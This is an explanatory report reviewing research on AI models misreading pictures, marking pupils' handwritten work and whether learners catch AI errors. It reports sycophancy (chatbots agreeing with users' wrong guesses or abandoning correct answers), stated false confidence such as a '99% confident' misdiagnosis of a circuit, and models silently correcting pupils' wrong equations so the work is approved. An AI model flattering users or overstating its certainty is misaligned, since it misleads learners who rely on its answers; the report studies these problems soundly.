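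There is less sign of progress on pictures that contradict expectations. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate of the 16 models on normal pictures in CounterCount, at 96.9%, but it scored 47.5% on the altered ones, lower than some models that anyone can download. Alzahrani and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, and its three attempts at "cirto" are too few to judge it by.

Some errors would remain even if models read pictures perfectly. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 25 models by cause. Misjudging what was visible caused 53% of them, and faulty logic caused 5%. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something that was not directly visible, such as a person's motive. With diagrams, *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) found that misreading was the less common problem. Its main model had transcribed the diagram exactly in 115 of the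 144 cases it got wrong.

The difference probably comes from the questions. Guo and colleagues used everyday scenes and excluded anything that needed calculation, whereas *Seeing vs. Counting* paired clean, labelled drawings with difficult computations. Schoolwork lies somewhere in between. In the physics textbook problems that Syal and colleagues tested, half the wrong answers came only from misreading the figure.

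### How one misread value spreads

Suppose a pupil photographs a velocity-time graph and asks for the acceleration and the distance travelled. The line rises steadily from 2 m/s to 8 m/s over 4 seconds. Many textbook graphs start at zero, and a system might read this one as starting at zero too.

| Step | Correct reading | Start misread as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting velocity | 2 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Acceleration = change in velocity ÷ time | (8 − 2) ÷ 4 = 1.5 m/s² | (8 − 0) ÷ 4 = 2 m/s² |
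| Distance = average velocity × time | (2 + 8) ÷ 2 × 4 = 20 m | (0 + 8) ÷ 2 × 4 = 16 m |
| Check: final velocity² = starting velocity² + 2 × acceleration × distance | 64 = 4 + 60 | 64 = 0 + 64 |

Both columns use the right formulas, with correct arithmetic and consistent units. If a careful pupil tried the last formula as an extra check, it would work in both columns, because every number in the second column depends on the same misread value. If she asked the system to check its calculation, it could truthfully reply that every step was valid.

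The only mistake is the statement that the velocity starts at zero. It will probably appear in the first line of the explanation, where it looks like a summary of the question. A pupil who is unsure about the physics is likely to concentrate on the formulas below it. As with the misread circuit, the pupil can find the error only by checking the explanation against the picture.

### Students with faulty circuits

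*Chat Debugging* (Hu and Ash, 2026) examines what happens when students send photographs of real equipment. It covers 17 chat logs from a 2025 practical exam at Oklahoma State University, in which third-year engineering students had 30 minutes to find the fault in a circuit. Seven logs included photographs of the circuit, and the others contained only typed descriptions or pictures of the exam questions.

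The chatbots had a lot of knowledge about circuits, and their first suggestions often included the true fault. But almost all of their factual errors came after they received a picture. Hu and Ash attribute this to difficulty judging how wires and components are arranged in three dimensions. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits Dan's results.

One student photographed an amplifier that produced no output. After more than four minutes of reasoning, ChatGPT 5.1 replied that a black clip was on the positive rail, one of the strips that supply power to the board. The clip was on the negative rail, where it belonged, but from the camera's angle it covered the plus sign. ChatGPT also misidentified the hole holding one end of a resistor because it missed a bend in the wire.

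Another student's circuit board had no fault. The problem was a setting on the oscilloscope, the instrument that displays the signal. ChatGPT asked for a photograph, then said it was "99% confident" that the student had connected the wrong pins of a chip. It named pins 5, 6 and 7, but the student had used pins 1, 2 and 3. At its request, the student sent a clearer photograph. ChatGPT's next reply was even more confident, stating that "THIS photo confirms exactly what the problem is", and made three more false claims about the board.

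A language model generates a phrase like "99% confident" in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the number was not a measured error rate. The student sensibly supplied a better picture, but the model repeated the same mistake with more stated confidence. The second photograph may have failed to help because the first diagnosis was already in the conversation and influenced the next reply.

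The study has only 17 logs, so it can show that these errors happen but not how often. About 100 students took the course over the two semesters, but the logs came only from those who chose to use AI and agreed to take part. Hu and Ash did not compare how many students found the fault with and without photographs. The study also used models from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra might follow the wires better.

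### Right answers from misread pictures

Kanade and Ganu (2026), in *Do You See Me*, used 150 picture puzzles of the kind found in IQ tests to examine how often a right answer rests on a misread picture. They classified each error in the explanations given by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, as one of perception, reasoning or arithmetic. Among responses with a correct final answer, 29% contained a perception error, and only 54.8% were free of errors of any kind.

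In one puzzle, Claude had to decide which of two sets a figure belonged to. In set B, the number of shaded boxes always equals the number of stars, and the number of crossed boxes equals the number of circles. Claude correctly chose set B, but said the reason was that the black squares in that set are grouped at the bottom, which was neither the rule nor an accurate description of the picture. When the researchers asked how many stars one of the boxes contained, it answered two instead of four.

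Multiple-choice questions make such lucky answers more likely. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified or counted shapes correctly 23% of the time when it had to write its own answer and 42% of the time when it could choose from a list. These are old models, but the newer Gemini 3 Flash also gave right answers after misreading the picture in the question about liquid on a slope.

When an AI gives the right answer to a picture puzzle but explains it wrongly, a pupil who only wants to check her own answer may lose nothing, but one who wants to understand the puzzle learns a false rule. The rule looks reliable because the final answer is correct. If she checks that answer in the back of the book, she will find that it is right and may trust the rest of what the AI told her about the picture.

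### Agreeing with a learner's mistake

Learners often include their own ideas in a question. One of the Oklahoma students, who had confused two different controls, described a combination of probe and oscilloscope settings and asked Gemini whether it was correct. A question like this encourages the answer "yes". The student with the working circuit board also implied that something was wrong with it by sending ChatGPT a photograph and asking for help, and ChatGPT reported a fault.

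Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. The best-known study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five chatbots on text alone. When users added a wrong guess to a question, the chatbots' accuracy fell by up to 27%. The chatbots also often abandoned correct answers when asked whether they were sure. Training seems to be part of the cause. Companies train models on people's ratings of answers, and the people in this study sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one that didn't.

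In *Have the VLMs Lost Confidence?*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) found the same behaviour with pictures. Models that had answered a question about a picture correctly often changed their answer when the user insisted on a wrong one. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, and current ones may be better at keeping a correct answer when a user disputes it. This was still a practical problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too agreeable.

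This makes a picture question riskier for a learner who has already misread the picture. Suppose she asks, "The graph starts at zero, so is the acceleration 2 m/s²?" Her question contains the wrong value, which is also what a typical graph would suggest, and the system has to contradict her to answer correctly. If it agrees, she will probably treat the reply as a second opinion, although the system may only have repeated hers. The same tendency could affect how a system marks a pupil's work.

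### Why a good explanation persuades

Explanations make people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which people judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law school entrance test with an AI system's help.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models with explanations of different lengths. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although those answers were no more accurate. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

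Neither study used pictures or tested pupils learning a subject. Pupils might be more cautious because they answer to a teacher, but they also know less about the subject, which makes a wrong explanation harder to spot. On balance, the effect is probably at least as strong for them.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant finding for misread pictures, although its participants also worked without pictures. They answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. But they relied less on the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so they were evidently reading it closely enough to notice.

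A reasoning error can leave a contradiction of this kind, such as a total that doesn't match the numbers above it, but a reading error often leaves none. In the graph example, the acceleration, the distance and the extra check all agree with one another, so a pupil who reads every line carefully has no more reason to doubt the answer than one who skips to the end.

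## How well do they judge a learner's own written or drawn work?

AI systems describe a pupil's work less accurately when it contains a mistake, and they sometimes report the right answer instead of the wrong one the pupil wrote. But the newest systems come close to human markers on whole exam papers when they are given a detailed marking scheme.

An AI system that relies on what usually comes next in a solution can misjudge a pupil's work, because it may describe the usual solution and attribute it to the pupil. The system can safely rely on such patterns when it is solving the problem itself.

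### Describing pupils' work

The most detailed evidence on schoolwork comes from DrawEduMath, a collection of 2,030 images of pupils' answers to 188 mathematics problems, from primary school to the end of secondary school. The pupils used ASSISTments, an American online learning platform, and either drew on a screen or photographed their work on paper. Lucy and colleagues used the collection to test 11 models from 2025.

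Teachers described every image and answered questions about it, such as how many triangles the pupil had drawn. AI models turned the teachers' descriptions into many more questions and answers. The researchers put all the questions to the 11 models and counted an answer as correct if it meant much the same as the teacher's. Three language models judged this by majority vote, and their ratings agreed fairly well with people's.

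All 11 models described learners' work less accurately when it contained a mistake. Drawings for some problems are harder to read, so Lucy and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on right and wrong answers to the same problem, and the gap remained. It ranged from about 6 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 10 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

Pupils who make mistakes might also send in messier pages, which could explain why the models score lower on their work. To test this, the lead author neatly redrew 336 images with a digital pen, one correct and one incorrect answer per problem, keeping everything in its original position. The table shows how many percentage points lower each model scored on work with mistakes.

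| Model | Original images | Redrawn images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.2 | 7.3 |

The models generally did better on the neatly redrawn images, so untidiness causes errors, and pupils who work on paper may get worse results than those who draw on a screen. But untidiness explains less than half of the gap for Claude and none of it for Gemini. The lead author had also used the teachers' descriptions to interpret unclear marks, so the redrawn images were probably easier to understand as well as neater.

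Lucy and colleagues suggest that the models tend to describe a pupil's work as if it were correct. In the paint example, for instance, a model reported 9 squares instead of 12. In another case, a model was asked how many dots a pupil had included in her array. She had not drawn an array, but the model gave the number of dots in a correct one.

To see how common this was, the researchers compared four models' wrong descriptions of work containing mistakes with what most pupils who solved the same problem correctly had done. Between 29% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 35% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the wrong descriptions matched, so the other two-thirds or so need a different explanation. Some of the matches could be coincidence, since a model that miscounts squares will sometimes get the expected number. The researchers did not estimate how often that would happen.

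Training may be part of the cause. Companies want models that produce correct mathematics, so they mostly train them on correct mathematics. The training data contains relatively little of the faulty working that a teacher sees every day.

### Wrong sums that become right

A later experiment, *DiploMat* (Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, 2026), did allow for chance misreadings. The researchers built false equations such as 37 × 9 = 533 (the correct product is 333) from recordings of people's pen strokes, so they knew exactly which digits each person had written. If a model copied the equation as 37 × 9 = 333, they counted a repair. Since a model could also misread a 5 as a 3 by chance, they used each model's other misreadings to estimate how many repairs were coincidental.

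Ten models that anyone can download made 431 repairs in total, about ten times as many as expected by chance. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama also tested three commercial models, having them read each of 300 false equations three times.

| Model | True equations copied exactly | False equations copied exactly | Repairs in 900 readings | Repairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.2% | 16.8% | 31 | 4.0 |
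| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.1% | 86.1% | 10 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.3% | 83.4% | 11 | 1.6 |

GPT-6 Luna, which free ChatGPT accounts were using in November, made the most repairs. Its copying scores probably understate how well it read, because it often replied in a format that the researchers' program could not use. GPT-6.1 Sol made too few repairs to rule out chance.

The two stronger models were 8 and 11 percentage points less accurate at copying false equations than true ones, a gap similar to the one in DrawEduMath. Repairs, where a model turned a false equation into a correct one, account for only about one point of that difference. Most of the extra errors were other misreadings, so a bias toward reading work as correct is only part of the problem, even for current models.

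Still, there is strong evidence that arithmetic causes the repairs. The downloadable models usually read the same handwriting correctly when the researchers asked for a single digit instead of the whole equation. When the false equations were typed as text rather than shown as pictures, no model repaired more than 0.7% of them. Four specialised handwriting recognisers, which were not trained on large amounts of ordinary text, made only three repairs in 1,600 readings.

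Repairs were much more common on photographed pages. Kawakatsu and Ishiyama used 232 handwritten solutions, each with one deliberately wrong number. The ten downloadable models wrote the correct value instead in 7% to 32% of readings. They wrote an incorrect value equally far from the original only three times in nearly 7,000 readings. A full page of working may give a model stronger clues about what the number should be, but the researchers did not test that explanation. They also did not try the commercial models on these pages.

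For a pupil who wants her work checked, a repair is worse than most misreadings because it turns her wrong equation into a true one, so the system marks her answer as right. This would be rare with the clean single equations. If a fifth of a class's answers were wrong, the downloadable models would wrongly approve between 2 and 16 of every 1,000 answers. Telling the models to copy the equation exactly, even if it was wrong, reduced repairs in all ten, but six still made clearly more repairs than their ordinary misreadings would explain.

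### Saying whether work is right

In DrawEduMath, the AI systems scored lowest on questions about whether the pupil's work was correct. About half of these were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pupil had put the decimal point in the right place. Nearly all the others were open questions about what errors the pupil had made.

Some models scored close to 50% on the yes-or-no questions, about what guessing would give. In 59% of these 2,274 questions, the pupil had done the step correctly. Lucy and colleagues scored the questions with correct steps separately from the rest, so that a model could not do well simply by approving everything.

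Some models reported errors that weren't there, while others missed real ones. Even successive models from the same company behaved differently, so a teacher who learns that one version is too lenient can't assume the same of its replacement.

The models' own descriptions improved these judgements almost as much as the teachers' accurate descriptions did, which suggests that the models can judge a page better if they describe it first.

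DrawEduMath covers only English-language work from one platform, and an estimated 85% of the images come from American schools that receive federal money for pupils from low-income families. The 2025 models are no longer the strongest available. GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessors at reading charts and following lines, so it would probably do better on DrawEduMath too, but those general improvements don't show how much the gap in performance between right and wrong work has narrowed.

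### Marking graphs of motion

*Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (Zammel, Soares and colleagues, 2026) examined marking by two models, one of them GPT-6 Astra. The study used four exercises that ask students to sketch a graph of an object's motion. In one, a car drives forward, stops for a few seconds and then reverses. The researchers used computer-made graphs instead of students' drawings, and gave the two models different graphs and different marking rules.

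GPT-5.1 had to award full marks or none for each requirement, such as showing the car at rest. An image generator made about 300 answers per exercise by distorting correct graphs.

One velocity-time graph was in disconnected pieces, and its line branched, so the car seemed to have several velocities at once. GPT-5.1 gave it 10 out of 10, with the explanation that a flat section on the zero line showed the car had stopped. But a flat section only shows that the velocity is constant. The car is at rest only if that velocity is zero, which the drawing didn't establish because it had no clear zero level.

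GPT-5.1 gave the 300 answers to this exercise an average mark of 8.16 out of 10, and it gave at least 16 of them less than 6. No person marked the same graphs, so it is impossible to tell how many of the high marks were deserved.

GPT-6 Astra could award partial marks for a requirement. It marked 6,000 graphs that a program had made by gradually changing the answer to one exercise into the answer to another.

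GPT-6 Astra applied the physics correctly in several of its judgements. One graph of position against time rose to a narrow peak and then fell, which meant the car stopped only for an instant, but the exercise required it to stop for several seconds. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the difference and withheld the four marks for stopping, giving 6 out of 10. In a velocity graph, it gave no marks for a flat section above the zero line because the car would still be moving. GPT-5.1 had ignored the same point in the broken graph.

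The AI's partial marks were harder to justify. It gave one upward-bending curve 2.5 marks out of 3 for acceleration, on the grounds that the curvature might not have passed a threshold of 0.05. The axes had no numbers and the instructions did not say how to measure curvature without them, so nobody could have checked whether the curve passed. A student who lost this half mark would learn very little about what to change.

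The two sets of results can't show whether GPT-6 Astra is the better marker, because the graphs and rules were different. The researchers informally asked it to review the 10 out of 10 that GPT-5.1 had given. It criticised the unclear zero level, but mentioned the broken and branching lines only after the researchers drew its attention to them. A second AI system asked to check the first one's marking may therefore miss an obvious fault.

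The study used four exercises, artificial drawings and examples that the researchers selected, so it shows that such errors can happen but not how often they would happen in a class. Zammel and colleagues advise teachers to review these marks, including full marks, before using them.

### Agreement with human markers

Studies of real handwriting give a better idea of how often systems and people disagree. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs*, Levine, Aenlle and colleagues (2026) used 600 photographed answers from two courses at an American university. The course instructors and three AI models marked the answers against a scheme with five to nine items per question.

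Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best. It agreed with the instructors on 96% to 99% of items in three questions from a classroom activity, and on 89% and 93% in two exam questions. The exam question with 89% agreement had five items, so Gemini still disagreed with the instructors more than once for every two students, on average.

Most of Gemini's disagreements (87%) came from misreading the page rather than misapplying the scheme, and they favoured the student about two and a half times as often as they went against her. Gemini was given the reference solution, and when a photograph was blurred or rotated, it sometimes reported text that resembled the solution but wasn't on the page. In one case, it noted that the photograph was sideways but still described a complete, correct calculation that the student had not written. Some errors went against the student, such as when a model rejected a rounded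 decimal that was equivalent to the exact fraction in the reference solution.

These students could preview and crop their photographs before sending them, but blur still caused many of the errors.

For long exams, the newest results are much better than those from two years ago. In *What a difference two years make*, Kortemeyer (2026) had GPT-6 Astra mark 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich and compared it with the systems in two earlier studies of the same exam. The table shows how closely each system's marks followed those of the teaching assistants. A value of 1 means the AI marks rise and fall exactly in line with the human marks, and 0 means no such relationship.

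| Work | 2024 study | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Hand-drawn diagram | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Numerical calculation | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Whole exam | 0.46 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.94 |

Marking of the diagram improved most, probably in part because the earlier systems converted each page to text before marking it. If the text left out a line the student had drawn, the marking model had no record of it. GPT-6 Astra worked directly from the scanned pages. It also had the questions, the worked solutions and a 95-item marking scheme, so the improvement may not be due to the better model alone.

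The 0.94 for the whole exam overstates how accurate the marking was in detail. If the assistants give a student the first two of four marks and the AI gives her the last two, their totals match even though they disagree on every mark. A consistently generous system could also score 1, and GPT-6 Astra on average gave nearly 2 points too many out of 69.5.

GPT-6 Astra also recommended some parts for human review. Leaving these out raised the value for the exam from 0.94 to 0.98, but left only 63% of the marking decisions to the AI, and 46% for the problem that included the diagram. The system seems to have had some ability to identify difficult cases, although Kortemeyer could not tell exactly how it chose them.

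Other 2026 studies also found good overall agreement but problems in the details. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked 520 handwritten submissions from a university course and India's selection for the Physics Olympiad. Its marks produced the same five-student team as the official ones, but it still had difficulty giving exact partial marks, especially for experimental work.

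*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared Gemini 3.8 Flash with human markers on mathematics scripts. The model and the markers agreed on whether the student had passed in 85.3% to 92.0% of cases, and nearly all the disagreements were over students close to the pass mark. In a few cases where the marks differed widely, the AI was right and the human marker had made a clerical error. Human marks are therefore an imperfect standard, and some disagreement over partial marks is normal between human markers too.

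Leniency varies by system and task. Gemini 3 Flash usually erred in the student's favour, but *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) found that an AI system gave 3,945 answers an average of 0.40 points less than teaching assistants did. Most marks were close, with a few large differences. The gap can also be large for work that isn't handwritten. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), GPT-6 Sol gave 56 student projects an average of 48 points out of 100 less than teaching assistants did, while Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 10 points less. The AI systems used a slightly different marking scheme and had no record of how the students' code ran, which may explain part of the difference.

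A pupil at home usually has no marking scheme to give the system, and this probably makes a large difference. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) describes a study by Yiğiter and Boduroğlu in which ChatGPT marked Turkish undergraduates' handwritten answers. ChatGPT's agreement with human markers was low without set criteria and high with them. The Zurich and Illinois results are therefore a better guide to what a well-prepared teacher could achieve than to what happens when a pupil sends a photograph and asks whether the work is right.

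### Why weaker students bear more of the risk

Even if a system made errors at the same rate for every pupil, its approval would be less reliable for a weaker one. Suppose it misjudges 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers, and that one pupil gets 90 out of 100 questions right while another gets 40 right. On average, 1 of the 82 answers it approves for the first pupil would be wrong, compared with 6 of the 42 it approves for the second.

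| | Stronger pupil | Weaker pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers marked right | 81 | 36 |
| Wrong answers marked right | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong answers marked wrong | 9 | 54 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 9 | 4 |
| **Share of ticks that are mistaken** | **1%** | **14%** |
| **Share of crosses that are mistaken** | **50%** | **7%** |

The stronger pupil can nearly always trust a tick, but half of the crosses she receives are mistaken, though she is also more likely to be able to defend her answer. Crosses are usually right for the weaker pupil, but one in seven of her ticks is mistaken. Each mistaken tick leaves her unaware of a misunderstanding, with little reason to look at that answer again.

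The DrawEduMath results suggest that the real difference is larger, because the models also read work with mistakes less accurately. Lucy and colleagues warn that using such systems could widen existing gaps in achievement. Their evidence is indirect, though, because they compared pieces of work rather than pupils, and a strong pupil's wrong answer would have counted as work with a mistake.

The marks from Zurich show a similar pattern in places. Based on the trend across all students, GPT-6 Astra would give about 1.1 of the 5.5 points for the numerical calculation to students who got zero from the assistants, and about 5.4 to those who got full marks. Some of this is unavoidable, because a mark can't fall below zero and any error in marking a zero-mark answer must therefore raise the mark. Across the whole exam, GPT-6 Astra was about equally generous to weak and strong students.

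When an AI system marks a correct answer wrong, the pupil at least has a reason to complain. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher describes a marking tool that sometimes took off points because a screenshot had cut off part of the page or the writing was too faint. When students objected, the teacher checked their work and restored the points. A pupil practising alone has nobody to appeal to, and if she isn't confident, she may replace a correct method with a wrong one.

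Teachers may not catch these errors either. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports an experiment in which teachers reviewed identical student work with a score they believed came from either an AI system or another teacher. When the score was too harsh, the resulting unfairness was 22% larger if the score was labelled as AI-generated, but the label made no significant difference when the score was too generous.

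## Do learners check the answers, and do they notice errors?

Most learners say they check AI answers at least some of the time, but they can still miss most of the errors. In one experiment, people learning statistics reported only about 15% of a chatbot's mistakes. Engineering students who had to judge answers to physics questions one by one rejected 92% of the wrong ones. A pupil who uses AI to learn something new is probably more like the statistics learners.

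The engineering students saw the physics questions as pictures, and children in a classroom study shared their screens with an AI tutor. The surveys of checking habits covered AI use in general. The other studies used text chatbots, except for one that used a robot.

### What learners say they do

In April 2026, Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students in Great Britain for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), by the Policy Institute at King's College London. According to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026), 15% said they always check what AI produces, 28% usually do, and 19% rarely or never do. Of the students who used AI, 85% had found problems with its output, most often factual errors (37%) or invented material such as sources and statistics (31%).

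British teenagers give similar answers. In the National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy*, which covers 2025, 42.8% said they checked AI output because it could be wrong, and 25.1% said they just copied it. Both figures were slightly higher than in the 2024 edition, *Children, young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy*, where they were 39.9% and 20.9%.

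Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) covers 1,017 US teenagers, 70% of whom used AI for schoolwork. These users could choose several options when asked how they used it: 35% said they got an answer and improved it based on what they knew, 25% said they used an answer exactly as it came, and 43% said they used AI to check their own finished work. Pupils in the last group at least have their own answer to compare with the AI's.

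Surveys find much higher rates of checking when they ask whether students check at all, rather than how often. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of the students who used AI reported at least one way of verifying its output, depending on the assignment. At least seven in ten named "manual reasoning", which could mean anything from solving the problem again to reading the answer and deciding it made sense. Testing is a more definite check, because faulty code often fails when it runs. For algorithms assignments, 87.8% of students tested the output, compared with 27.5% for human-computer interaction. A pupil asking about a food web can't check the answer this way, because there is no code to run.

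Students may also check an answer without being able to judge what they find. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of university students endorsed checking answers, but fewer felt they had become better at judging accuracy. One student looked up data and citations in authoritative sources but had little confidence in evaluating AI output.

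Some students check a chatbot's answers by questioning the same chatbot. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46% of students' comments on how they spot errors described some form of verification. Some students compared the answer with lecture slides, a book or their own notes. Others asked the same model again, asked it to elaborate, or asked how confident it was. One student explained that an answer that changes each time usually means the model is guessing. A changing answer is a reasonable warning sign, but a stable one is weak evidence of correctness, because models often repeat the same mistake.

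### What chat records show

Records of students at work show much less checking than the surveys suggest. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave 212 university students a GPT chatbot to use while studying game theory or Python programming. The researchers read the chats from a 20-minute assignment and classified each student by their main behaviour.

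| Main behaviour | Game theory | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Copied AI answers with little thought | 47 | 28 |
| Tried problems before asking | 47 | 16 |
| Did not use the chatbot | 33 | 5 |
| Found and corrected AI errors | 24 | 0 |
| Checked or questioned AI answers | 7 | 5 |
| **Total** | **158** | **54** |

Only 12 of the 212 students mainly checked the chatbot's answers, and another 24 mainly corrected errors. Students in the other groups may still have checked occasionally. They could also have compared an answer with the course reading, which everyone could consult, without mentioning it in the chat. But the researchers counted asking the chatbot to confirm its own solution as checking, so some of the 12 may not have used any other source.

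The payment scheme probably discouraged checking, because students competed for bonuses that depended on their marks and on how quickly they finished. Homework often creates a similar incentive, because pupils who finish sooner have more free time.

Some students do catch errors in ordinary use. The chat logs in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) include a student who received 11 as the mean of some scores and replied, "isnt it 12.167?" Another had a problem about two sets of numbers and asked whether it mattered that 6 belonged to both, which ChatGPT had overlooked. ChatGPT accepted the correction in its next reply both times.

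One student could compare the AI's answer with her own value for the mean, and the other could compare it with a detail noticed in the question. If the AI misreads a graph, a student could similarly notice that the line starts at 2, not zero. But a chatbot's agreement with a correction does not confirm that the student is right, because chatbots sometimes accept wrong corrections too.

### Children who shared their screens

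In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) studied 23 German pupils aged 9 to 13 who were learning Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks. Each pupil talked to a tutor based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received pictures of the pupil's screen. Beforehand, the pupils watched a video explaining that the tutor could be wrong, and their teacher encouraged them to question doubtful answers.

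The children often had reason to question the tutor's replies. The tutor missed the error in 61.5% of the 603 replies where an error in a child's program was under discussion, although several of these replies could be about the same unresolved error. It also made a central factual error in 17% of its 1,170 replies about the tasks. For example, it told one child to use the direction -90 for the down arrow, but in Scratch -90 points left.

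After the lesson, 9 of the 23 children agreed that they trusted the tutor's answers to always be correct, and only 7 said they had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense. During the lesson, 4.4% of the children's spoken prompts corrected the tutor, and some of these were complaints about its pace, such as telling it that they hadn't finished. Their most frequent prompt was "yes". In one exchange, a child answered "yes" and the tutor then wrongly confirmed that the blocks were correctly nested.

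These pupils had an unusually good way to check, because they could run the program and watch what the cat did. One child complained to someone nearby that the tutor said "that is great" when told that the program didn't run properly. But pupils can't tell from a failed run whose mistake caused it, and a beginner who has followed the tutor's instructions may well assume that she put a block in the wrong place.

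The study is small, and the tutor ran on a model from 2025. Background noise and the children's short answers may have contributed to its errors. When an adult tested the same tasks in a quiet room with a slightly earlier version of the model, that version missed errors in only 15.7% of the relevant replies. The children's trust is still striking because they had seen a warning that day and the errors were frequent.

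### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

The most detailed evidence on noticing errors comes from a study of a text chatbot. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson topics. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems on a site similar to an online course and used the chatbot as they wished.

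Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), even though the conditions favoured checking. They had an online textbook and could use search engines at any time. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

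Learners who encountered the errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that people were not assigned to groups purely at random, so some of the gap could reflect differences between them. But a gap of at least 30 percentage points is hard to explain that way, especially since the errors concerned the topics the problems covered.

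Some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button, so 15% could understate how many they noticed. The practice results suggest that this was not the main reason for the low figure, because if most learners had recognised the errors and looked up the right information, they should have done much better on the problems.

Many participants checked the chatbot's answers only when they conflicted with what they already knew. This is a sensible way to save time for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may know too little for any conflict to arise, or may have a misconception that a wrong answer confirms.

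Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when a topic was new to them. Tiffany Li, who led the study, attributes this partly to the chatbot's fluent and confident style. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often. In a later paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), the same team adds that learners can have too much to think about at once or care more about finishing the immediate task.

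In the study, non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Reading in a second language may make it harder to tell a false statement from a misunderstood one, though the study did not establish this as the cause.

The errors reduced practice accuracy most among learners with less prior knowledge and among women. These are not the same groups that reported fewer errors, so reporting rates only partly show which learners the errors harm. A learner who misses an error may still solve the problem because she already knows the method.

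### Engineering students judging physics answers

Deutsch and Oca got a very different result at Duke University with 38 engineering students who had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student saw pictures of four multiple-choice questions, each with GPT-5.1's answer and a short justification. Two of the answers were wrong. The students had to say whether each of the four was correct, without using AI.

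| GPT-5.1's answer | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

Together, the students rejected 70 of the 76 wrong answers they judged (92%). They also rejected 16 of the 76 right answers (21%). The paper states at one point that students were worse at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones, but its counts show the opposite.

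More than half of the 22 misjudgements concerned one correct answer, about electricity and magnetism. Students needed a background in only one of the two subjects to take part, so some may not have studied electricity and magnetism. That could explain why they were less able to recognise that the answer was correct.

The students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were highly confident in most of their judgements, including several in which they accepted a wrong answer. Students who felt more confident about detecting AI errors tended to score slightly lower, although that result could be due to chance.

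Students who used AI more often also scored lower, and the statistical evidence for this link is stronger. The score counted all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right answers, so frequent users may have accepted more wrong answers, rejected more right ones, or both. Their lower scores therefore don't show that they trust AI too much. This ambiguity also makes it less surprising that, in the statistics study, people with less chatbot experience reported fewer errors.

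### Why the results differ so much

Prior knowledge is one likely reason. The Duke students were judging material from courses they had taken or were taking, while much of the material was new to the statistics learners. Research with much younger pupils also suggests that prior knowledge matters. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 primary school pupils in Years 3 to 5 interact with a robot that used ChatGPT and sometimes gave wrong answers to maths questions. Most pupils could tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of year group. Those who answered the questions correctly themselves were better at spotting the robot's errors.

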